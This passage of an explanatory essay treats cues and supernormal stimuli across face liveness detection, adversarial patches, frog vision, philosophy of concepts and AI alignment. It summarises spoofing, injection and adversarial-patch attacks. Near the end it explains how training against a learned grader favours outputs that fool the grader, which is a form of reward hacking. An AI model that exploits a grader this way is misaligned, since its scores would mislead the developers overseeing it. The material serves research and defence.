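|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| The same, with its edges and the attacker's hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 2% | 49% |
| Secret type 1 | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| Secret type 4 | 13% | 42% | 66% |
| Secret type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 6% |

The best programs detected photographs very well, but they didn't always detect other attacks. Kakao-001 caught almost every photograph but missed half of the masks. The perfect score for masks comes from only 207 pictures, so that program's true error rate could still be above 1 percent.

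### Newer government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested complete systems with volunteers and phones. Some systems were *active*, requiring the user to do something, such as turn their head, and others were passive. In the first test, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median system accepted 2 percent of printed photographs and screens, but the worst accepted 88 percent.

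DHS held a second test in 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems stayed within the required limit for accepted attacks, compared with three of the six active ones.

| System | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive system P9 | about 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds |
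| Active system A5 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds |
| Active system A2 | about 6% | 0% | not reported |

Paravision (2026), the company behind P9, says its system beat the best active system on both security and ease of use. This is true if the best active system is A5, the only one within all the limits. But A2 accepted no attacks, so a bank that cared mainly about security might prefer it.

Even P9 would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If 10 of every 10,000 checks were attacks, P9 would catch nearly all ten but would also reject about 50 genuine users, so about five in six of its alarms would be false.

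### Generated faces and injected video

Software can now generate a video of someone's moving face from photographs. Playing that video on a screen in front of a camera is an ordinary presentation attack, and reflections or a visible screen edge may reveal it.

In an *injection attack*, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds video directly into the app, for example through a virtual camera, a program that the device treats as a real camera. The video contains no screen, paper or mask for a liveness detector to find. A detector that catches every photograph could therefore accept an injected video, unless it can detect signs that the video was generated or check that it came from a real camera.

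NIST left injection attacks out of its test, so its low error rates for photographs and screens don't show how well systems detect injection attacks. Some laboratories now test for these attacks separately. Biometric Update reports that the company FaceTec completed separate sets of assessments by the laboratory BixeLab for presentation attacks and injection attacks.

### Glasses, patches and written words

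An attacker can also add a misleading cue to a real face or object. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues printed computed patterns on eyeglass frames. The patterns could hide the wearer from a face recognition program or make it identify the wearer as someone else, though people could easily see that it was the same person in odd glasses.

An *adversarial patch* is a small computed picture that changes a classifier's answer when placed in a scene. Brown and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. Unlike a perturbation, a patch is plainly visible, and an attacker can design it to work in many scenes rather than one photograph.

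Casper and colleagues made patches with an image generator, so that the patches contained recognisable things instead of computed noise. They printed the best 10 of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine ordinary objects, such as a banana and a toaster. ResNet50 recognised all nine objects without a patch. With a patch beside them, its average confidence in the category the patch was meant to suggest was 31 percent. The results varied widely, and average confidence doesn't measure how often the network gave the wrong answer.

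Casper and colleagues also pasted ordinary, patch-sized pictures of the target category into scenes. These produced an average confidence of only 0.24 percent, so a computed patch for "pufferfish" can influence the network far more than a small picture of a real pufferfish. This makes the patches good candidates for supernormal stimuli. The two figures are not strictly comparable, however, because the researchers selected their ten best patches but not the best natural pictures.

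Written words can have a similar effect, and making them takes no computation. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures, where the words in a picture are often a good cue to the caption.

Written words still sway some newer vision-language models, such as InternVL3.5-8B in Gavrikov and colleagues' tests. A robot using such a model to sort objects could put an apple in the wrong box because of the label on the apple.

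### Are patches like eyespots?

Butterfly eyespots inspired the adversarial attacks that Casper and colleagues designed. Most adversarial perturbations look like noise to people, but an eyespot is a feature that people can see and describe. They call attacks that use such features *feature-level*. They argue that eyespots are also robust, since the same markings work on different observers, against different backgrounds and in different viewing conditions.

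When a feature can be described, a person can guess what the network has learned and test the guess. Patches that made ResNet50 mistake bees for flies often contained coloured balls, so Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's answer changed from bee, with 55 percent confidence, to fly, with 97 percent confidence. They tried up to ten natural objects for most of these tests and displayed the six most successful of 50 pictures, so the examples show that such mistakes exist but not how common they are.

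The comparison with eyespots is weaker. As their main example, Casper and colleagues say that eyespots stun the predators of the ringlet, a brown butterfly with small rings near the edges of its wings. They cite a review called *Do animal eyespots really mimic eyes?*, a question biologists have not settled. The ringlet is also a poor example. *Attack risk for butterflies changes with eyespot number and size* found that single eyespots more than 6 mm across intimidated predators, but that many small ones near the edge, about 2 mm across, attracted them. If the ringlet's markings protect it, they may therefore do so by distracting predators.

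Eyespots also seem to work less reliably than Casper and colleagues suggest. Postema's model caterpillars benefited from them inside rolled leaves but not on open ones, and in the experiment on marginal eyespots, the spots deflected attacks only in unusual light.

Another difference is that ResNet50 has to assign the image to a category, so the label "fly" is plainly an error, whereas a bird may hesitate without mistaking the butterfly for anything.

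Patches and eyespots are both small, visible features that can change the response to a whole animal or scene. People can describe a patch as "coloured balls" without knowing what made the network output "fly". Eyespot research carries a similar risk, because people can call a marking "an eye" without knowing what makes a bird retreat.

Networks can learn to resist the patches. Casper and colleagues trained ResNet50 to choose between pairs of similar categories, such as lions and tigers, using pictures with and without patches. Its accuracy rose by an average of 60 percentage points. This doesn't show that the network would resist a new kind of patch.

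### Independent cues

A second check helps most if it uses a different cue. Suppose each of two checks accepts 10 percent of attacks and rejects 1 percent of genuine users, and a person has to pass both. If the checks' errors are independent, 1 percent of attacks pass and about 2 percent of genuine users fail. If both checks look for the edge of a screen, an attacker who hides the edge will get past both, and 10 percent of attacks may still pass.

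Ngan and colleagues found that adding the scores of four of the more accurate programs worked better than the best single program against every kind of impersonation attack. The programs must therefore have made partly different errors, even though they were all given the same pictures.

Active and passive systems may also complement each other. The second DHS test divided attacks into class A (printed photographs and screens), class B (simple masks and cut-out photographs) and class C (attacks with special equipment or expensive materials). The company Aware entered one active and one passive system. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the company says that its active system blocked all class A and B attacks and its passive system blocked all class C attacks. A combination might block all three classes, but it would also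 reject any genuine user whom either system rejected.

### Depth, infrared and challenges

A depth sensor can measure how long light takes to travel to each part of a face and back. On a real face, the nose is closer to the sensor than the ears, whereas a photograph is flat or gently curved. Checking for this difference stops most attacks with paper and screens but not a well-shaped mask.

An infrared camera can help distinguish materials, because skin, paper and silicone reflect near-infrared light differently. An ordinary screen emits very little near-infrared light, so a face shown on one may look dark to the camera. An attacker then needs an object that resembles a face in both ordinary and infrared light. NIST did not test depth or infrared sensors, so its results may underestimate how well phones with them detect attacks.

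*Challenge and response* adds a cue that the attacker can't know in advance. The system might ask the user to turn left or blink, or it might flash a random sequence of colours and check their reflection on the face. A photograph can't respond, and a recorded video will usually show the wrong movement. But an attacker can follow the instructions on live video while software replaces their face with another person's, so challenges work less well against generated faces than against recordings.

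Challenges also cause systems to reject some genuine users. In the first DHS test, the median active system accepted genuine users 85 percent of the time, while the median passive system accepted them every time. Biometric Update reports that active systems had an error rate of 9 percent for people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent for older people.

### Cues that are costly to fake

A defence can be useful even if an attacker could beat it, as long as the attack costs too much. Let s be the attack's chance of success, G the gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt. The attack pays on average if

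s × G > c

Suppose a stolen account is worth £500. A £1 photograph that succeeds 2 percent of the time is worth using, because it brings in £10 on average. A £400 custom mask that succeeds 20 percent of the time brings in only £100 on average, so the attacker would lose money. A check that forces the attacker to use a mask therefore protects this account, even though masks fool it one time in five.

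The same mask might be worth making to get into an account with £100,000. Faking a cue can also become cheaper per victim. A mask resembles one person, but a program that generates faces can imitate thousands, which spreads its cost over many attacks.

Ideally, the cue is hard for an attacker to fake but takes no effort for a genuine user to present. Depth is one such cue, because every living face already has it. Some animal signals are similar. The colour of a gull's bill spot partly reflects the bird's diet and health, so a sick gull can't easily produce a bright one.

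### When a liveness detector learns a shortcut

*From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) notes that most liveness detectors are trained only on pictures labelled "live" or "spoof". A detector can then use any consistent difference between the two sets as a proxy for a living person. If the developers take the live pictures with one phone and the spoof pictures with another, the detector may learn to recognise the phone.

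The NIST results contain a likely example. When the edges of the photograph or screen and the attacker's hands were out of view, error rates rose for every program. One program, alice-001, accepted none of the attacks when the edges and hands were visible but at least about 6 percent when they were not. A hand holding a rectangle is strong evidence of a spoof, so a detector should use it, but an attacker can hide it by moving closer to the camera.

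Detectors can do much worse on pictures from a collection they weren't trained on. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) trained networks on one collection and tested them on others, where their accuracy was usually between 35 and 70 percent. One network's accuracy averaged 50 percent, and its two error rates also averaged 50 percent, which is no better than chance. The collections differed in both cameras and attacks, so we can't tell from these figures which difference lowered accuracy more.

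Howard, Plesh and colleagues separated some of these factors in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026). They photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and tested nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1 percent of genuine users. Seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3 percent of genuine users on every phone in office lighting, but only one did so in very dim light.

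One system rejected no genuine users in office light. In dim light it rejected 66 percent of those photographed with an iPhone 14, 38 percent with a Google Pixel 7 and 4 percent with a Samsung Galaxy S22. Errors in dim light don't by themselves prove that a system uses a shortcut, because darkness removes information that any detector would need. But this system accepted most people photographed with the Samsung, so those pictures evidently contained enough information. It may have been responding to how the other phones process dark pictures, for example by smoothing out noise, instead of to signs of a living face.

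Howard and colleagues tested only genuine users, so they did not measure how many attacks each system would accept in the dark. They warn, however, that complaints from genuine users, who make up most of the people using these systems, may push the owner to loosen the threshold. The system would then accept more attacks even in good light, where it had been working well.

Developers can make shortcuts less likely by training the detector to estimate the depth of each part of the face or to find reflections, as well as to give a yes-or-no answer. This directs it towards differences between skin and paper. Others combine several collections of pictures, so that no single camera or room predicts the answer. These methods help, but *DINOFAS* (2026) reports that detectors still become considerably less accurate when the cameras, lighting or materials change. An attacker can exploit this by finding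 one material that wasn't in the training pictures.

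## Does a system that follows a cue have the concept?

If a liveness detector rejects living people because of how one phone processes dark pictures, it may seem to lack the *concept* of a living person. Philosophers use "concept" to mean the mental representation with which a thinker picks out a kind of thing. For example, having the concept of a cat allows someone to think about cats as opposed to dogs.

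The same argument applies to a gull chick that pecks at a striped rod. Call the cue C and the target category K. The argument has three premises:

1. C controls the system's response.
2. C sometimes occurs without K, and K sometimes occurs without C.
3. When C and K occur separately, a system that follows C is detecting C and not K.

Experiments can often show that a cue controls a response and can occur alone, but that is not enough to prove the conclusion that the system lacks the concept of K.

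### One response or the whole system

An experiment usually measures one response, which another part of the system may correct. A monkey's face cells respond mainly to an eye at first and to more of the face a moment later. Similarly, a person's first impression of a wall socket may be of a face, but the person doesn't believe it is one or act as if it could speak.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a related explanation for why people can often guess how a network will label a meaningless image. Zhou and Firestone suspect that networks judge appearances much as people do, but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is, because nobody trained them to.

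To show that a cue controls the whole system, an experimenter would have to find that the system still makes the same mistake when it has more time, other views or input from other senses. Most people would mistake a good wax apple for a real one until they bit into it, but that is no reason to think they lack the concept of an apple.

### Cues that match the target in nature

Two different rules can agree on every case seen so far. Buckner discusses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, every green emerald is also grue, so the emeralds examined so far fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. A system that had learned only from those emeralds could be following either rule.

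Concepts can differ even if they always apply to the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of creatures with a heart and creatures with a kidney. Even if every animal with one organ also has the other, thinking of an animal as having a heart is different from thinking of it as having a kidney. A detector that was right about K in every natural case could therefore still be detecting something else.

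The difference between following a cue and having the concept matters more in practice when the surroundings change. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the example of a doorbell. As long as only people ring doorbells, a ring means that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and a ring would no longer be reliable evidence of a visitor.

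### What the frog's eye responds to

Frogs seem to be a clear case of detecting C and not K. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a dangled piece of meat, but will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move.

Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain. They placed a grey metal hemisphere in front of the eye and used magnets to move small objects on its inner surface. They found four main groups of fibres, which responded to sharp edges, small curved objects, moving edges and dimming light.

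The second group of fibres, which Lettvin and colleagues called *convexity detectors*, is the most relevant to flies. A typical one covers a patch of the scene about 7 degrees wide and responds to dark objects up to about 3 degrees wide that move into it. It doesn't respond to the straight edge of a large dark square, but it does respond when a corner enters first. Objects lighter than their background have almost no effect, so a pale insect on a dark leaf should hardly excite it.

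The fibre also responds to movement against the background. It did not respond when Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

These recordings show that the frog's eye picks out small, dark, moving things before any signal reaches the brain. They don't show that these fibres make the frog snap, because the frogs lay still throughout. But frogs do snap at small, dark, moving things, and nothing in their later processing seems to correct the mistake before they leap.

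### The disjunction problem

Small, dark, moving things cause the signal in the frog's brain, but that doesn't mean the signal represents them. If a representation stood for whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Suppose that someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Cats and crumpled paper can both cause this thought, so on this theory it means "a cat or crumpled paper", and it is true. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is an either-or statement. A theory of representation has to explain why a representation stands for some of its causes, while others lead to mistakes.

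Many philosophers have looked for the answer in biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. If the frog's signal also has a function, a mistake might be a case in which the signal fails to do what it evolved to do.

**Dretske** held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he saw that this function can be unclear. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to mud without oxygen, and a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is merely to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, and the bacteria's history fits both. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect something definitely represents it. By this standard, a frog with one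 fixed way of detecting flies would not definitely represent them. Dretske later dropped this requirement as a condition for representing anything.

Jerry Fodor argued that evolution can't settle whether a frog snaps at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things in its habitat are flies, snapping at them is just as useful as snapping at flies. He adds in *Against Darwinism* that even if catching flies is an adaptation, it doesn't follow that the frog evolved a mechanism *for* catching flies as opposed to black specks.

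The usual reply, that natural selection depends on causes, works for hearts but not for frogs. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive. With flies, both properties mattered, because the frog snapped at the fly when it saw something small and dark, and was fed because the fly was nutritious.

Ruth Millikan works out what a signal represents by looking at the part of the animal that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system helped earlier frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her view the signal represents frog food. Critics object that this can make the content too specific. Snapping would also have failed to help a frog if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so her theory might imply that the signal represents "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

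Paul Pietroski raises a related difficulty with a thought experiment. He imagines colour-blind creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a pleasant response to red. They then climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. Millikan's theory implies that their response represents the absence of snorf, and she accepts this result, even though a kimu would run into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag.

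**Karen Neander** looks instead at what the visual system evolved to respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so natural selection can't have favoured it for doing so. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving. It can still be wrong, as when a frog with certain brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

| Philosopher | What the frog's signal represents | Is it mistaken about a moving pellet? |
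|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing definite, if the frog can't learn other ways to detect flies | No definite answer |
| Fodor | Evolution doesn't determine it | Evolution doesn't determine it |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |

Millikan's answer contradicts the claim that a system that follows C can only be detecting C, whereas Neander's supports it, at least for simple perception. Neither view has prevailed, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists attempts by more than a dozen philosophers to answer Fodor's objection and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

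But all four philosophers would expect the frog to snap at the pellet. They disagree only about whether its visual system has made a mistake. The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument did. It shows that a frog can't tell food from a moving pellet by sight, which is often all anyone needs to know. For a machine, what counts as an error depends on the designer's purpose, whatever the internal signals represent.

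### Patterns that people can't see

The argument also assumes that people can tell which of a system's cues belong to K. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that image classifiers use patterns that people don't notice but that help to classify new photographs. Buckner argues that a pattern's usefulness doesn't prove that it is a real feature of the thing in the picture, because it could be an *artefact*, a product of how the system processes its input.

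Artefacts can be good evidence. A lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the light came from, but its shape depends on the lens, and nobody standing in the scene would have seen it. Buckner reports that sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest in Germany gave him migraine auras, jagged disturbances that spread across the field of vision. He had them nowhere else in the country, so each aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

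Some real features are invisible to people. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see bright contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dark to us. Buckner speculates that complex patterns that people can't see could have helped AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition.

He proposes three ways to tell real patterns from artefacts:

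- **Finding the cause.** Researchers traced the checkerboard patterns in some computer-generated pictures to the way the networks step across an image. Once they knew this, they could reduce the patterns.
- **Comparing methods.** A pattern is less likely to be an artefact if very different learning systems find it in the same data.
- **Intervening.** If changing the pattern in the world changes other things in a predictable way, it is probably real. Treating Buckner's migraine would have changed nothing about the forest.

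The rulers in the skin cancer photographs show why none of these tests is enough on its own. Many different networks could learn to use the rulers, so comparing methods would not reveal the problem. Intervening would reveal it, because putting a ruler beside a mole doesn't make the mole cancerous. But intervention can also reject good cues. Eyes are an excellent cue to a face, but covering a person's eyes doesn't stop the person from having one. Buckner accepts that requiring a pattern to have such effects might be too strict.

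What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. The director J.J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, and one fan counted 721 of them. The flares are part of the film for a viewer but a nuisance for someone trying to measure objects in the scene.

### Crude cues as teachers

A system that starts with only a crude cue may later learn more. In Morton and Johnson's theory, for instance, a mechanism called CONSPEC directs a newborn's gaze to faces so that a second mechanism, CONLERN, can learn about them. A computer model has shown how this kind of learning can work for hands and for the direction of another person's gaze.

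Hands are hard to learn about because they are small and constantly change shape. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012), Ullman, Harari and Dorfman gave a program one simple cue they called a *mover event*, in which something moves into part of the picture and then a stationary object there moves or changes. The program can detect this from motion alone, without recognising any objects.

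Ullman and colleagues showed the program about 65 minutes of video of people moving around and handling things. It learned in three steps:

1. It collected the picture regions in which mover events occurred and used them as examples of hands. About 65 percent really did show hands.
2. It trained a classifier on these examples. At first the classifier found only 2 percent of all the hands in the videos, mostly ones grasping objects, but 97 percent of its detections were correct.
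3. It followed the detected hands for up to two seconds to see them in other positions, and learned where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. Hands that it recognised by their appearance taught it new body positions, and familiar body positions taught it new appearances.

After three rounds, the program did almost as well as one trained on examples that people had labelled. Ullman and colleagues also tried starting with three general methods, such as picking out the most eye-catching regions. These did far worse, with hands appearing in fewer than 2 percent of the regions that each one selected.

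The program learned about gaze in a similar way. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so at each mover event the program stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the object. It could then estimate a new person's gaze direction almost as accurately as adults.

The program learned to recognise hands that weren't moving anything, so it no longer depended on the cue it had learned from. This doesn't show that babies learn in the same way, and the program also relied on a built-in face detector and a built-in method for learning how parts of the body fit together. Learning from the cue could also lead to mistakes. Ullman and colleagues predict that babies who often saw a machine moving objects would come to expect hand-like behaviour from it.

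A later study, *Gaze following requires early visual experience* (Zohary, Harari and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the teaching has to happen early. It tested Ethiopian children who had been almost blind from cataracts since infancy and had surgery at about 11 years old on average. On a screen, a person's head or eyes turned to one side, and a balloon then appeared on the same side or the opposite one. The children had to touch the balloon as quickly as they could. The table shows how much faster they were when the balloon appeared on the side the head or eyes had turned to.

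| Group | Head turned | Eyes moved |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery in late childhood | 60 milliseconds | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Surgery within months of birth | 30 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds |
| Normal sight, blurred pictures | 42 milliseconds | 52 milliseconds |

After late surgery, the children could see which way the eyes had moved, but this had no reliable effect on their speed. Zohary and colleagues propose that the children had been able to learn from head turns before surgery, even with very blurred vision, and that they could no longer learn about eyes in the same way afterwards. The groups were small, and the children who had early surgery were Israeli, so their upbringing differed in other ways too. But such general differences don't easily explain why the late-surgery group responded normally to heads and not to eyes.

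### What genes can specify

Crude cues might also explain how evolution can influence what people care about. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a 2022 Alignment Forum essay, argues that genes can't directly make people fear death, because people have to learn the concept of death and no one could predict from the genes which brain cells will represent it. The essay compares this with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Someone who wants an AI to value trees can't tell before training where its network will represent them.

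Genes can, however, connect a simple detector to the cells of the eye, because those cells develop in predictable places. For example, genes could build a circuit that responds to cute faces and produces a feeling of reward. According to the essay, complex values must come from simple circuits like this combined with learning.

Concepts usually form in roughly the same part of the brain, but the essay argues against the idea that genes could use this to locate the concept of a person. The brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept, yet blind people care about others too.

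A commenter raised a stronger objection. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that controlled hunger, fear and other bodily states. As the cortex learns about the world, it also learns to predict signals from these circuits, which links its concepts to them. Just imagining an armed stranger can make a person's body react with fear. The author agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts this way.

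Genes might also select a brain cell by what it responds to, without specifying where it is. In principle, they could encode a few rough examples of trees and strengthen the connections of whichever cell responded most to those examples. This shows only that such a mechanism is possible.

The program that learned about hands suggests that genes may not need to find a finished concept. They could specify a cue that picks out examples, and learning could use those examples to build a concept that stays connected to the original reaction to the cue. Several cues could teach the same concept, so a blind child might learn to care about people through voices and touch. On this account, the essay is right about what genes can specify directly, but this constraint limits human values less than it may seem.

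### When something searches for high scores

The difference between a cue and its target matters most when something selects inputs for the response they produce. AI developers often train one model, a *learned grader*, to score the outputs of another, then train the second model to get higher scores. If the grader follows a cue to good work, this training favors the outputs with the strongest cue, whether or not they are good. It may produce supernormal stimuli for the grader, which are outputs that score higher than good work does.

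Suppose that the best honest answers get 9 points out of 10, and that one answer in a million is nonsense that the grader gives 10. If a program picks the highest-scoring of n random answers, the chance that it picks nonsense is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking nonsense |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% |

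The grader is equally accurate in every row. Training can also find such answers faster than random choice, because it changes the model step by step toward higher scores.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay from 2024, makes this point about any function that is almost always right about natural inputs. It describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, where both spheres had many more than three dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet the boundary it had learned was the wrong shape, and both spheres contained points it would misclassify that the random tests had missed.

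Bladon and Bent (2026) searched for an image that would raise the activity predicted by the brain model TRIBE v2. The model predicted about four times as much activity for the resulting image as for a photograph of a face. If that prediction were used to reward a program for drawing faces, training could push the program away from realistic faces and towards images like the one the search found.

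Researchers disagree about whether better training can remove such weaknesses. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, predicted that learned boundaries would always have odd exceptions that a powerful search could find, and that more computing power would not remove them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work for altered images if the model was large enough and had enough data.

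*Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites two results that favour Christiano. Madry and colleagues used adversarial training on a network that reads handwritten digits. After that, a program could fool the network only by making changes that people could see, such as erasing part of a 9 so that it looked like a 4 or a 7. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did something similar with photographs of animals, computing changes of up to 30 units on a scale where two photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes that altered the networks' answers also altered people's, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

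These results show that a network's weaknesses can become more like our own, but not that a learned grader would be safe. As one commenter on the essay points out, adversarial training requires a list of permitted changes and the right answer for each changed input. It is reasonable to assume that a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. But a grader that judges plans or actions might face almost any kind of input, and people might not know the right score.

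### How robust does a concept have to be?

Animals manage well with concepts that could be fooled by a determined search for their weaknesses. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* reports that researchers computed small changes to pictures to alter the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. The neurons were about as easy to mislead as adversarially trained artificial networks. In one case, the changes made neurons respond to a picture of a dog as if it were a pressure gauge.

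Monkeys recognise dogs well in everyday life, so a useful concept evidently doesn't need to withstand every change to a picture. One reader of the paper extended this to ethics, arguing that our concept of "good" is probably about as robust as our concept of "dog", because the parts of the cortex that handle abstract ideas have much the same structure as those that handle vision. If so, a machine might learn a concept of "good" as robust as ours.

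This argument has two gaps. The experiment tested neurons, not the monkeys' decisions, and another reader bet that a macaque would get the right answer if it had more than 100 milliseconds to look. The similarity between the two parts of the cortex is weak evidence about ethics, because how robust a concept is depends on what someone has learned as well as on their brain's structure.

Our concepts may be only moderately robust, and work because nobody is searching very hard for their weaknesses. The reader who compared this with ethics drew the same pessimistic conclusion. If a very capable system arranged someone's surroundings to excite the brain cells with which that person recognises virtue, everything would seem virtuous to that person but not to others. He wondered whether using the median response of 100 people would help, since it could cancel out individual quirks. But Gaziv, Lee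 and DiCarlo's altered pictures of animals changed the answers of people in general, and a median would not correct a mistake that most of the group shared.
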